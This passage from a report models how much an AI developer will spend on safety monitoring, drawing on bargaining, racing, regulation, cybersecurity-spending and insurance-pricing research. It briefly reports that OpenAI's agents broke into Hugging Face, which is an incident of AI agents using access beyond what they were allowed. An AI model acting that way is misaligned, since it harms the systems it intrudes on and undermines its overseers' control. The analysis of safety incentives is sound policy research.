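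Chakravorti criticises the filing for counting the losses AI could cause Anthropic's shareholders but not those it could cause everyone else. A prospectus is meant to protect investors, so the filing is a good source on private losses but a poor one on external losses. Chakravorti's own 103-entry register of AI risks identifies who bore the losses, so it could help with the external ones. But a developer's monitoring would be unlikely to catch some of the harms it lists, such as the declining skills of a doctor in Poland who relied too much on an algorithm.

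### Whether reputation already makes developers pay

One objection is that developers already bear much of the loss from the harm they cause, because it damages their reputations. Businesses that buy AI models can switch to another developer, and they may do so after an accident even if nobody sues. Nolan reports that Anthropic, for example, has warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protections in their contracts.

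Reputational damage alone would raise the invented developer's budget to the social optimum only if each incident cost the developer another $6 billion. If it loses 50 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales, that would mean losing $12 billion of sales per incident, or 60% of a year's revenue, on top of the business it already loses.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, three weeks into the third quarter. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic nonetheless struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, and attributes this largely to how good customers found each company's models. This is rough evidence that customers don't care mainly about harm to outsiders.

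This is weak evidence against the reputation argument, because OpenAI might have grown even faster without the break-in. The harm was also probably far below $6 billion, so a proportionate penalty could have been too small to notice. Still, the quarter suggests that ordinary differences in quality can outweigh the effect of a well-publicised accident.

Anthropic also warns investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in IPO filings, so a forecaster shouldn't give one warning much weight. Still, this warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers fully reward a developer for being careful.

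Reputation probably deters harm to users better than harm to strangers, because customers who hear that other users were harmed learn about their own risk. Suppose the invented developer loses further profit to its rivals equal to half of the $3.3 billion of harm to users and deployers. Its private loss rises to $3.65 billion and its best budget to $101 million, which is 63% of the social optimum, up from 44%.

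## Adding customers, suppliers and rivals

So far, the invented developer's customers have affected its budget only by leaving after an accident, but they can also affect it beforehand by paying more for a safer AI system. Nikita Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* works out how much of that extra money reaches the developer when several competing deployers use the same system. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that all run customer-service chatbots.

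### One developer and several deployers

The companies act in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over its fee.
3. Each deployer chooses how much more to invest in the safety of its own version.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and the market sets prices.

Investing means collecting data for safety training. The developer's data, *n*, help every deployer, while a deployer's own data, *k*, help only that deployer. (The smallest possible *n* is 1, which stands for the system's safety before any extra work.) A deployer's cost per unit of output is

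*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained system and *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce. The exponent ρ measures how well the developer's general data transfer to a deployer's task. If ρ is 0.5, 100 of the developer's data points are worth 10 of the deployer's own.

The accident term has the same form as the Gordon–Loeb power curve, so the solution looks familiar. If a data point costs a deployer λ, it aims for a total safety level of

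*T* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β))

and collects whatever the developer hasn't already provided. *A* measures how strongly the deployer's profit responds to its costs. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, *bA* is the expected loss and 1/λ is α.

### Why deployers spend more than suits their industry

Suppose there are five deployers (*m* = 5), β is 1, and their products have a similarity γ of 0.8, where 1 would mean identical. When safety work saves one deployer $1 on its existing output, its profit rises by $1.41, because lower costs also let it take customers from the others. Its four rivals together lose $1.03, so the industry gains only 38 cents. The deployer responds to the $1.41, while five deployers acting together would respond to the 38 cents. The ratio is

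(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ) = 4.4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.7

With β = 1, the safety level grows with the square root of this ratio, so deployers invest about 1.9 times the industry optimum.

That is too much only from the industry's point of view. Consumers gain another 81 cents, mostly through lower prices. With their gain included, the deployers' target is only about 9% too high, and that figure still leaves out the harm to accident victims.

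### Why the developer may spend less

The developer spends money on monitoring before it negotiates fees, so it can't threaten to withhold the work, and it gets only a share of the benefit.

If the developer and deployer have equal bargaining power and the deployer pays a flat subscription, the developer receives 50 cents of each dollar that its work saves the deployer. With payment per token (a fragment of text, the usual unit of billing), it receives only about 35.5 cents. A higher fee per token raises the deployer's running costs and reduces its sales, so each dollar of fees costs the deployer $1.41.

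The developer's safety level is proportional to this share raised to the power 1/(1−ρ), which is 2 when ρ is 0.5. Compared with the level that the companies would choose if they coordinated, the developer therefore provides

- 0.355² ≈ 13% with per-token fees
- 0.5² = 25% with subscriptions.

These percentages hold only if the deployers also invest and the developer wants to go beyond its baseline of 1. The table shows one case that meets both conditions. It assumes that a data point costs a deployer twice what it costs the developer, and that deployers aim for a total of 12. Total cost is given as a multiple of the developer's cost for one data point.

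| | Developer's level, *n* | Each deployer's data, *k* | Total safety level | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token fees | 3.1 | 10.2 | 12 | 104 |
| Subscriptions | 6.3 | 9.5 | 12 | 100 |
| Coordinated | 25 | 7 | 12 | 94 |

The products are equally safe in all three rows. As long as deployers make up the difference, a developer that invests too little wastes money, because five companies each pay for work that one could have done more cheaply. If both kinds of data cost the same, the developer with per-token fees wouldn't go beyond its baseline.

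The comparison changes if deployers leave all the safety work to the developer, which can happen when there are many deployers. By the same formulas, the developer would then provide about 19% more safety than is best for the industry with per-token fees and 50% more with subscriptions, because competing deployers value safety highly. These amounts would still be only 56% and 70%, respectively, of the level that is best for companies and consumers together.

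### What happens under regulation

Tsoy's formulas give the following results when deployers also invest.

| Policy | Developer's investment | Deployers' investment | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for deployers, above their target | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Audit that requires more from the developer | Higher | Lower | Same, unless very strict |
| Higher fines on deployers for accidents | Same | Higher | Higher |
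| Subsidy to deployers | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Subsidy to the developer | Higher | Lower | Same |

Forecasters could easily misjudge the effects of fines and audits. Higher fines make deployers safer but don't change the developer's budget. An audit raises that budget, but in the example total safety wouldn't rise unless the audit pushed the developer's level above 144. A moderate audit would still save the industry money by moving work to the company that can do it most cheaply. If rules are too strict, deployers may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market.

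Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from deployers to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes the cost on. Who is liable matters much more in De Chiara and colleagues' model, probably because customers there can't observe the developer's investment, while Tsoy's deployers know it when they bargain.

Tsoy's model covers safety training rather than monitoring, and ordinary errors such as toxic answers or bad advice rather than catastrophes. It also assumes perfect enforcement, identical deployers and an AI system that doesn't let one deployer drive the others out of business, so a monitoring forecast shouldn't use the 13% and 25% figures directly. The developer might also bargain better over monitoring, because it spends that money every year and could cut back if customers refused to pay. But it would still receive only part of what the monitoring is worth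 to customers.

### When a weak rule makes the product less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard below the deployers' target has no effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a standard the product already meets can make it less safe. The paper analyzes one developer and one deployer, who share revenue in fixed proportions. Each can improve both safety and performance, at a cost that grows with the square of the improvement.

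In the simplest example, each unit of safety brings in $1, which the two companies split equally, and an improvement of *x* costs a company *x*² dollars. The next small improvement costs 2*x* dollars per unit and earns the company 50 cents per unit, so each company stops at 0.25, bringing final safety to 0.5.

If a law requires the deployer to raise the product's safety to at least 0.4, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the deployer has to reach 0.4 even without its help. Final safety then falls to 0.4. The developer's revenue from safety falls from 25 to 20 cents, but it saves 6.25 cents in costs, so it ends up 1.25 cents ahead.

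| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Deployer must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Deployer must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Developer must reach 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In this example, any standard for the deployer between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove that some standards backfire whenever costs are quadratic and, without regulation, both companies would have invested in both safety and performance. In simulations, letting the companies bargain over their revenue shares didn't solve the problem. Regulating both companies can leave them both better off. In the last row of the table, each company makes 25 cents from safety instead of 18.75 cents, because neither has to worry that the other will do less.

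The two models differ mainly in how deployers respond to the developer. Tsoy's deployers aim for a fixed total, because each extra data point prevents fewer accidents than the last. They would make up for a developer's cutbacks even without a law, so a weak standard gives the developer no new reason to cut back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer normally adds a fixed amount, so a developer that did less would end up with a less safe product and lose revenue. A weak standard gives this developer a reason to cut back, because it forces the deployer to fill the gap.

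Tsoy attributes the different results to the quadratic costs and the lack of competition between deployers. The costs and how quickly the benefits of safety diminish probably matter more than the lack of competition, since each deployer in Tsoy's model chooses its safety level without regard to what the others invest.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer describes a company that builds software to summarize doctors' notes and whose own tasks include monitoring for errors. This company will probably behave like Tsoy's deployers if its customers insist on a certain error rate, but it is closer to the deployer in Laufer's model if it runs the same checks on whatever system it buys. A forecaster could look at whether deployers reduced their own checks after a developer improved its monitoring.

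### Rivals and the cost of delay

Competition between developers can reduce safety. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, by quevivasbien, gives a simple example with two companies. Taking a risk triples a company's payoff but creates a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

| Payoff to each company | Other company is safe | Other company takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
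| It is safe | 1 | 0.5 |
| It takes the risk | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Each company does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, but they both end up with 0.75 instead of 1.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to release dates. In the model, two developers improve their AI systems over time, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market. In Qi's example, that share is 70%, quality rises quickly and then more slowly towards 100%, and the units of time are arbitrary.

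- A developer without a rival would release at 2.40, with quality at 91%.
- The best time for society, which counts harm from poor quality, is 2.64, with quality at 93%.
- With a rival, the first release comes at 0.38, with quality at only 32%.

Nearly all of the lost time comes from the race rather than from the developers' disregard for harm to others. The size of the first mover's advantage matters a lot. If the first developer got 60% of the market instead of 70%, the same formula would give a first release at 0.72, with quality at 51%.

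Qi concludes that both developers release at 0.38, but this doesn't seem to follow from the numbers. A developer that let its rival release first and then released at 2.40 would earn about 40% more than one that released at the same time as its rival. The model is therefore better evidence that at least one developer will release too early than that all of them will.

Qi also finds that a minimum quality standard works better than a compulsory waiting period. A developer that has to freeze its system while it waits will finish the system earlier to keep its place in the queue, so the public will get a worse product. A waiting period does improve quality if the developer can keep working during it. Adding more competitors makes the first release earlier still.

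In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies the pace of research instead of a single release. In the main scenario, three developers racing each other take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that best served their joint interests. The risk of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4% under the rule. Raising safety research from 5% to 25% of every developer's computing power, without slowing the race, reduces the risk only to 54%.

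The 75% is an assumption borrowed from another group's scenario, so the comparison between options is more useful than the absolute levels. In this model, slowing down helps much more than spending more on safety, and one developer slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule. Gan also argues that audits, such as those that six AI and chip companies agreed to in September 2026, don't reduce the reward for speed.

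Developers may slow down if they can see their rivals doing the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which a developer keeps going while another step forward raises its future profits by a larger percentage than the added risk of disaster. Beyond that point, it wants to stop if its rival stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where both would want to stop. If each takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster strikes.

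A developer's position in the race may also affect its safety spending. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A laboratory game is weak evidence about large companies, but it suggests that forecasters should be more cautious about the safety budget of a developer that has just lost its lead.

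These findings don't translate directly into monitoring budgets. Gan holds safety effort fixed, and Qi's developers choose only a date. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer because it models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each devotes a larger share to speed. But UChicago Harris (2026) reports that when there are only a few companies, giving them more resources can lead to more safety. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a developer with more money will use it only to move faster.

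### When buyers pay for safety

Buyers can push developers to spend more on monitoring, but only if they can tell which developer is safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that customers often know an industry's reputation better than the quality of a particular product. A careless developer can then benefit from its rivals' good reputation. Business customers also struggle to foresee the consequences of using an AI system widely. Insurers can help by checking quality independently, and a developer can signal confidence by promising to cover customers' losses. It was too early in 2025 to know how much more careful these arrangements would make developers.

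Tsoy's bargaining shares give a rough idea of what safety could be worth as a selling point. Suppose deployers bear $2 billion of the unpaid harm from the hypothetical developer's incident. If deployers can see how well the developer monitors its system, the developer could recover 35.5 to 50 cents of each dollar it saves them through its fees. The incident would then matter to the developer as much as a private loss of $2.7 billion to $3 billion. Its best monitoring budget would rise from $69 million to $84 million with per-token fees, or to $90 million with subscriptions.

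A forecaster shouldn't add this to the earlier reputation adjustment, which raised the budget to $101 million. Both count money the developer gains or loses because customers care about their own safety.

### Whether a race hurts monitoring less than testing

A race between developers should harm monitoring less than it harms pre-release testing, because most monitoring happens while the product is already earning money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses delaying a release for additional testing as its example of how caution can lose a developer market share. Checking traffic after release doesn't cause that delay.

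The Gordon–Loeb formula can include the cost of lost time. If each dollar of safety work also costs the developer *d* dollars in market position, it should stop when the last dollar saves 1 + *d* dollars. With β = 1, the best budget is

*z*∗ = [√(α*vL* / (1 + *d*)) − 1] / α

Suppose testing and monitoring are equally effective, and the invented developer's inputs are otherwise as usual. If each dollar spent on testing also costs the developer a dollar of market position, the best testing budget falls from $69 million to $43 million. If each dollar spent on monitoring costs only 10 cents of market position, perhaps because checks slow down some answers and false alarms annoy customers, the best monitoring budget falls only to $65 million.

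A race could increase monitoring. If the developer tests less before release and its chance of an unmonitored incident rises from 20% to 30%, its best monitoring budget rises from $69 million to $90 million. But monitoring also competes with research for computing power and engineers. If each dollar spent on monitoring means giving up another 50 cents of value elsewhere, the original $69 million budget falls to $53 million. With both changes, the budget stays at $69 million. Expecting a fiercer race is therefore not enough reason to forecast less monitoring.

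Some monitoring causes delay. A developer may release a system to a small group and watch for problems before offering it to everyone. Qi finds that a larger first-mover advantage shortens this stage. Re-testing can also delay a new version, but it accounts for only 8% of the invented developer's itemized budget.

Competition between developers may affect how they act on monitoring findings more than how much they spend on monitoring. Withdrawing a system can weaken a developer's market position far more than discovering that it is faulty. A developer under pressure might maintain its monitoring budget but wait longer before acting on an alert, and a spending forecast wouldn't show that delay.

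## Comparing the result with how firms have spent on cybersecurity

The $69 million private optimum is what the invented developer would spend if it calculated its expected loss and budgeted accordingly. Companies have been setting cybersecurity budgets for decades, so a forecaster can check how closely those budgets follow such a calculation.

Evidence that firms underinvest in security would justify a forecast below $69 million only if it showed that they spend less than their private optimum. The formula already predicts spending below the social optimum.

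### What a breach costs the firm

In 2016, Sasha Romanosky studied 12,000 cyber incidents recorded by Advisen, a company that supplies loss data to insurers. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* reports that a typical breach cost an American company about $200,000 and that most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue. Romanosky counted costs to the firm itself, such as investigations, customer notices and lawsuits. For comparison, eWEEK's *RAND insurance payout study hints at smaller average data breaches* puts retailers' yearly losses of stock at 1.3% of revenue and online fraud at 0.9%.

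Romanosky suggested that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, concluded from the same study that companies are often better off spending too little on security and absorbing the cost of breaches. The two statements are compatible if Romanosky meant the right amount for the firm and Schneier meant too little for society, because a firm can gain by spending less than society's optimum but not by spending less than its own.

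Breaches have become more expensive since then. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a later version of the same data, with more than 150,000 incidents. Between 2008 and 2024, the median loss rose from $190,000 to $2.9 million after adjusting for inflation, and from 0.08% to 0.65% of the victim's revenue. The chance that a typical firm has an incident in a given year rose from 2.5% to 9.3%.

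The median understates expected loss because the worst 5% of incidents each cost the victim at least 117% of its annual revenue.

- If every incident cost the median amount, the expected loss would be 9.3% × 0.65% ≈ 0.06% of revenue a year.
- The worst 5% alone add at least 9.3% × 5% × 117% ≈ 0.54% of revenue a year.

Small firms probably suffer most of the losses that exceed a year's revenue, so these percentages don't apply to a company with billions in sales. But they show that the expected loss can be high even when the typical cost is low.

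Public records of costs also tend to miss damage to a firm's reputation. Event studies try to measure this damage by comparing a company's share price after a breach with the price expected without the breach. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) reviews these studies and finds little agreement. Garg and colleagues reported in 2003 that share prices fell by 2.7% within a day and 4.7% within three days. Ali and colleagues found in 2021 that shares could lose 15% to 18% over the following year. Other researchers found no significant change or a recovery within days, and Michel and colleagues found in 2020 that some firms' shares rose.

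A forecaster who used share prices could estimate a far higher private loss. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, a 2.7% fall would cost its owners $26 billion, thirteen times what an incident costs the invented developer. But if the price recovers within a week, long-term owners have no lasting loss that monitoring could have prevented. The conflicting results justify testing a higher private loss as a variation, but not replacing the central estimate.

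### Whether firms spend less than is best for them

One way to test for private underinvestment is to compare a firm's spending with the losses it still suffers. If the Gordon–Loeb power curve is right, the best budget is

*z*∗ = β*R* − 1/α

where *R* is the expected loss that remains after spending. For the invented developer, β is 1, *R* is $89 million and 1/α is $20 million, which gives the familiar $69 million. With β = 1, a firm that spends more than its remaining expected loss is spending too much by its own standard.

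In Romanosky's data, a typical incident cost about as much as the firm's annual security budget, and both were roughly 0.4% of revenue. Whether that budget is too large depends on whether the expected loss includes the worst incidents. Treating every incident as typical gives an expected loss of 0.06% of revenue, less than a sixth of the budget, so the firms seem to overspend. The expected loss from the worst incidents is 0.54%, which is more than the budget, so with those included the firms may be spending too little.

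This comparison is rough because it combines budgets from 2016 or earlier with losses up to 2024, and because the best budget could be nearly twice the remaining loss if β were 2. Still, it shows how hard it is to establish that firms spend less than is best for themselves. The claim that "firms underinvest" is therefore not a good reason for a forecaster to take a fixed percentage off the private optimum.

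Security executives tend to think firms spend too little. Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015) interviewed 40 executives, mostly chief information security officers at large organisations, for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*. Slightly more than half said their own organisation spent too little on security, and 46% said it spent about the right amount. When asked about their peers, 64% said they spent too little and 7% said they spent the right amount.

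These answers are weak evidence that private firms underinvest in security. Executives who run security departments have reasons to want larger budgets, and "too little" could refer to the firm's interests or the public's. IBM, which sells security services, sponsored the study and found most of the participants. The gap between 46% and 7% does suggest that many executives misjudge either their own firm's spending or everyone else's.

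### How companies set their budgets

Few of the executives calculated a return on security spending. When asked what drove their investments, they most often chose perceived risk reduction and compliance with rules. To prioritize threats, they relied mainly on industry best practice and on frameworks (structured lists of risks and protections, such as NIST's). Past attacks on their own firm came third. Numerical measures came fourth, and most of the executives who chose them ranked them only third in importance.

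One executive avoided telling the board that "there's a 20% chance of a $20 million breach" over five years, because such arguments don't persuade senior managers. The Gordon–Loeb formula needs those estimates of a breach's probability and cost. If a board never sees them, its budget can match the formula only by luck or because a framework happens to lead to a similar amount.

Firms don't always follow the frameworks they adopt. One organisation often ignored the top ten risks in its own framework and worked on the eleventh, which its security team considered the most important. Forecasters should therefore look for evidence that a developer has hired people or bought tools to carry out its published safety framework.

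Outside government, 88% of participants said their security budgets had grown, and the rest said theirs had stayed the same. When senior managers resisted a request, they often doubted that the security department could hire enough people and complete so many projects. Five executives felt they lacked support. Their firms had not had recent security problems and saw no need to do more than the law required.

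*Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms*, a 2018 survey by Gordon, Loeb and their co-authors, also found that firms were more likely to invest in cybersecurity if they treated it as an important part of their internal controls over financial reporting. Publicly traded American companies have to assess those controls, so going public could raise an AI developer's security budget. The effect on safety monitoring would probably be smaller, since a chatbot's bad medical advice has little to do with the accuracy of the company's accounts.

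Boards may also respond to the news. Security experts interviewed for *Inexpert Supervision* said directors without expertise often ask superficial questions, or ask "Could that happen to us?" after reading about another company's incident. In Moore and colleagues' study, most of the executives who had strong support from management attributed it to recent breaches in the news, especially the one at the health insurer Anthem.

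### What happens to spending after a breach

Mutallimov and colleagues measured how companies' finances change after an attack. For 338 incidents at American public companies, they matched the attacked company with similar companies in the same industry and compared their accounts from a year before the incident to a year after. Two quarters after disclosure, the attacked companies' selling, general and administrative expenses were about 7% higher than they would otherwise have been. For a company that normally spends $500 million a quarter on these expenses, that is an increase of about $35 million.

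This category includes lawyers, consultants and advertising as well as security staff, so it doesn't show how much of the increase paid for better protection. The increase after four quarters was an estimated 5.6%, though this figure is less statistically certain. The study doesn't follow spending beyond that point, so it can't show whether the increase becomes permanent.

The response also depended on the kind of attack. After data breaches, companies had about 13% more in liabilities by the third quarter and invested more in equipment and research. After ransomware attacks, in which criminals block a company's systems and demand payment, companies' earnings fell but they made no comparable investment. A costly incident therefore may not lead to a larger budget. A leak of users' conversations with a chatbot may resemble a data breach, while an attack that takes the chatbot offline may be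 closer to ransomware.

A company can have good reason to spend more after an incident, because the incident is evidence that its risk is high. Suppose the invented developer thinks its chance of an incident in a year without monitoring is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. If it has an incident before it starts monitoring, it should raise the probability of the 30% figure from 50% to 75%. Its estimated yearly risk then rises from 20% to 25%, and its best budget rises from $69 million to $80 million.

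That is only a 16% increase. One executive in Moore and colleagues' study had seen the security budget nearly double, during a period the executive called unique "because of the hype". The invented developer's best budget would double only if its expected private loss more than tripled. A single incident at another company would rarely justify such a large rise in expected loss, although it might if it led to new fines or made customers much less forgiving.

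In 2006, Brent Rowe and Michael Gallaher distinguished proactive security spending, which comes before an attack, from reactive spending, which follows one. Bitsight's *Security Risk Management*, written by a co-author of the research it describes, reports on a five-year study of 2,386 health-care organisations. Proactive investments were associated with fewer security failures than reactive ones and were more cost-effective. This doesn't prove that early spending caused the difference, because well-run organisations may both invest early and have fewer failures for other reasons. But it does suggest that firms that wait for a breach may be wasting money even if their total budgets are about right.

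### Why a firm might spend little

Romanosky argues that firms spend little because breaches cost them little. If that is correct, firms should raise their budgets when a breach would cost them more, for example after a regulator doubles its fines, even if no incident has occurred. A breach at an unrelated company should have little effect on their spending.

Firms may instead misjudge their risk. Their budgets would then jump after publicity that contained little new information, and fall behind the risk when nothing had gone wrong for a while. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of firms a careful estimate of their expected losses and comparing the two halves' budgets a year later. If the informed firms changed their spending more than the others, they had probably misjudged the risk before.

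Managers may also care too little about losses that will arrive after they leave. Suppose the invented developer's managers ignore the $700 million of each private loss that consists of damages and fines, because courts and regulators take years to decide. They then consider a private loss of only $1.3 billion and cut the budget from $69 million to $52 million. To detect this, researchers could compare firms whose executives hold shares for many years with firms that pay bonuses on the current year's profit. Short horizons should reduce spending most on slow projects and less on traffic checks, which work in the same year the developer pays for them.

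The interviews fit the explanation that firms misjudge risk better than the other two, because budgets rose after breaches at other companies and the least supportive boards were at firms without recent problems. But Moore and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and all three causes could operate in one company. According to the UK government's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks*, an official survey has collected data on the prevalence and cost of attacks on British businesses since 2017. Such a survey would need to follow the same firms over time and record their budgets, their own estimates of risk and how they pay their executives to distinguish between the explanations.

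### Adjusting the forecast

The Gordon–Loeb formula implies that spending changes smoothly with expected loss, but firms that follow frameworks, peers and recent incidents are more likely to keep roughly the same budget until something forces a decision, then raise it sharply. Present spending is therefore a better starting point for next year's forecast than the private optimum.

The hypothetical developer spends about $100 million a year on monitoring, according to the earlier estimate, and the formula suggests that it should cut this to $69 million. But none of the firms outside government that Moore and colleagues interviewed had cut its security budget, so a forecaster should expect the developer to stay near $100 million unless it is short of money. The interviews took place when breaches were getting a lot of publicity, and cuts may be more common in years when they get less.

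The forecaster then has to estimate how likely a jump in spending is and how large it would be. Suppose there are eight similar developers, each with a 4.5% yearly chance of a serious incident despite monitoring, and an incident at any of them leads all eight to spend more. If the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.955⁸, or about 31%. Most of a developer's jumps in spending would therefore follow an incident at another developer.

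How quickly spending rises depends on what the developer buys. The developer could raise the share of traffic that gets the slow check from 1% to 2% almost immediately, for $25 million a year. Hiring 15 more investigators would eventually cost $18 million a year, but only about $9 million in the first year if they joined at a steady rate. An incident early in the year would therefore raise spending from $100 million to about $134 million that year and $143 million the next.

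The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is about $110 million for the first year. But the developer will probably spend either about $100 million or about $134 million, so a forecast should give both figures and the 31% chance of the higher one. New legal duties and revised frameworks can also make spending jump, but governments usually announce them in advance, so a forecaster can often predict when spending will rise.

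The private optimum is more useful for forecasting over several years. Investors will eventually question a developer that spends far more than its losses justify, and a developer that spends far less will probably have more incidents. The formula can therefore indicate the level a budget is likely to drift toward, though not when it will get there.

AI developers may also be less reactive than the average firm. *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,083 managers in Europe, the UK and the United States and found that larger and high-tech firms tend to have more proactive strategies. However, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which fits the reactive pattern.

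### Where the comparison with AI fails

The invented developer's losses are much larger than those in the cybersecurity record. Among firms with more than $10 billion in revenue, the Cyentia Institute puts the median loss at $2.2 million and the 95th percentile at $266 million. The invented developer would lose $2 billion in a serious incident, or 7.5 times the higher figure. If its private loss were $266 million, its best monitoring budget would be about $13 million instead of $69 million. A forecaster who used loss figures from cybersecurity could predict a budget too small to pay for the monitoring developers already do.

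There are also very few AI developers, with only about 5 to 15 companies expected to fall under the European Commission's code, by its own estimate. If that is right, one company's decision can noticeably change total spending, whereas the average budget of several thousand firms hardly changes when one of them overreacts to a breach. One well-known accident could also change every developer's budget in the same month. So even a good estimate of how firms behave on average may poorly predict what AI developers spend in a particular year.

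Another difference is that a breached company is usually the victim of an attack, while an AI developer's own product may cause the harm. Cyentia Institute's data measure what incidents cost the victim firm. Such data would count the Hugging Face break-in as a loss to Hugging Face and might leave out what it cost OpenAI. Customers and courts may treat a company whose product did the damage more harshly than one that criminals robbed, which would raise the developer's private loss.

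Monitoring a product can bring in money as well as prevent losses. A developer can study failed answers to improve its next model, while a firm that blocks an intruder usually gains nothing it can sell. The developer might therefore be right to spend more than the optimum given by the Gordon–Loeb formula. For this part of the budget, car makers that track faults in vehicles already on the road may be a better comparison than banks that guard their networks.

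Cybersecurity records go back much further than any available for AI, but they have still been an unreliable guide to the future. The median loss per incident at retailers fell by 98% between 2008 and 2024, from $6.5 million to $142,000, while at professional services firms it rose about 25-fold. Cyentia Institute suspects that chip cards and payment-security rules helped retailers. Even a forecaster who knew the exact average loss in each industry in 2008 would have been badly wrong about later years.

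Mutallimov and colleagues cite a finding by Aldasoro and colleagues that an average of 184 days pass between the discovery of an incident and its appearance in a firm's books. An AI developer may have replaced the model by then. If so, its managers would base next year's budget on the cost of an incident involving a system that few customers still use.

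## Reading the price of insurance

Company accounts can take months to show what an incident cost, but an insurer has to estimate the cost in advance and loses money if the estimate is too low. A forecaster who understands how the insurer set its price can roughly infer the insurer's view of the risk.

### How a premium is built

A premium has to cover expected claims, expenses such as salaries and brokers' commissions, and a margin that rewards investors for bearing the risk. The loading is the part of the premium above expected claims.

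The margin depends heavily on how bad the worst years could be. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. Expected claims are $100,000 per client, or $100 million in total. If the losses are independent, about ten clients have one in a typical year, and the chance that more than 20 do is below 0.2%. Another $100 million in reserve would therefore cover the claims in nearly every year. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the reserve adds $8,000 to each premium.

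Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault that hits all of them at once. If the yearly chance is still 1%, expected claims remain $100,000 per client. But a bad year would cost the insurer $10 billion, so it needs $9.9 billion on top of the $100 million it collects for claims. At 8%, that adds $792,000 to each premium. A forecaster who mistook the whole premium for expected claims would overestimate the risk by a factor of about nine.

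AI is much like the second example. Three providers' models account for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that leads to "1,000 or 10,000 losses" (quoted in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS).

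Insurers also charge more when they are unsure of the probability. An insurer that puts a client's yearly risk between 1% and 3% may price it at 3%, because clients who know their own risk is high are the most eager to buy. Economists call this adverse selection.

### When insurance makes a developer more careful

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, 1972) distinguishes spending that makes a loss smaller from spending that makes it less likely. Insurance tends to replace the first type, since a firm gains less from limiting damage that its insurer will pay for. But it can increase spending on prevention if the premium falls when the firm takes more care. Monitoring can both limit losses and prevent them, so insurance could weaken a developer's incentive to end incidents quickly while strengthening its incentive to prevent them.

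Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analyzed insurers that can't easily see how careful their clients are. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. Insurers can limit it by making the client bear part of the loss or by checking how careful the client is. They can check when they sell the policy or only after a claim, which is cheaper because most clients never make one.

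Suppose the invented developer insures $300 million of its $2 billion private loss. If the insurer can't observe monitoring, the premium is the same whatever the developer spends, and the developer considers only the remaining $1.7 billion. With the usual α = 0.05 and β = 1, its best budget is

(√(0.05 × 20% × 1,700) − 1) / 0.05 ≈ $62 million

instead of $69 million. The yearly probability of an incident rises from 4.5% to 4.9%.

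If the insurer can observe monitoring, it can set the premium at 1.3 times expected claims, a loading of 30%. The insured $300 million then costs the developer as much as $390 million of uninsured loss would. Its best budget is

(√(0.05 × 20% × 2,090) − 1) / 0.05 ≈ $71 million

At the original $69 million, another $1 million of monitoring would lower the yearly probability by 0.05 percentage points, which saves the developer $850,000 of uninsured loss. If the premium responds, the developer also saves $195,000 on insurance, for a total of $1,045,000. The extra million is therefore worth spending only if the premium responds.

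| Amount insured | Best budget if the insurer can't see monitoring | Best budget if the premium tracks monitoring |
|---|---|---|
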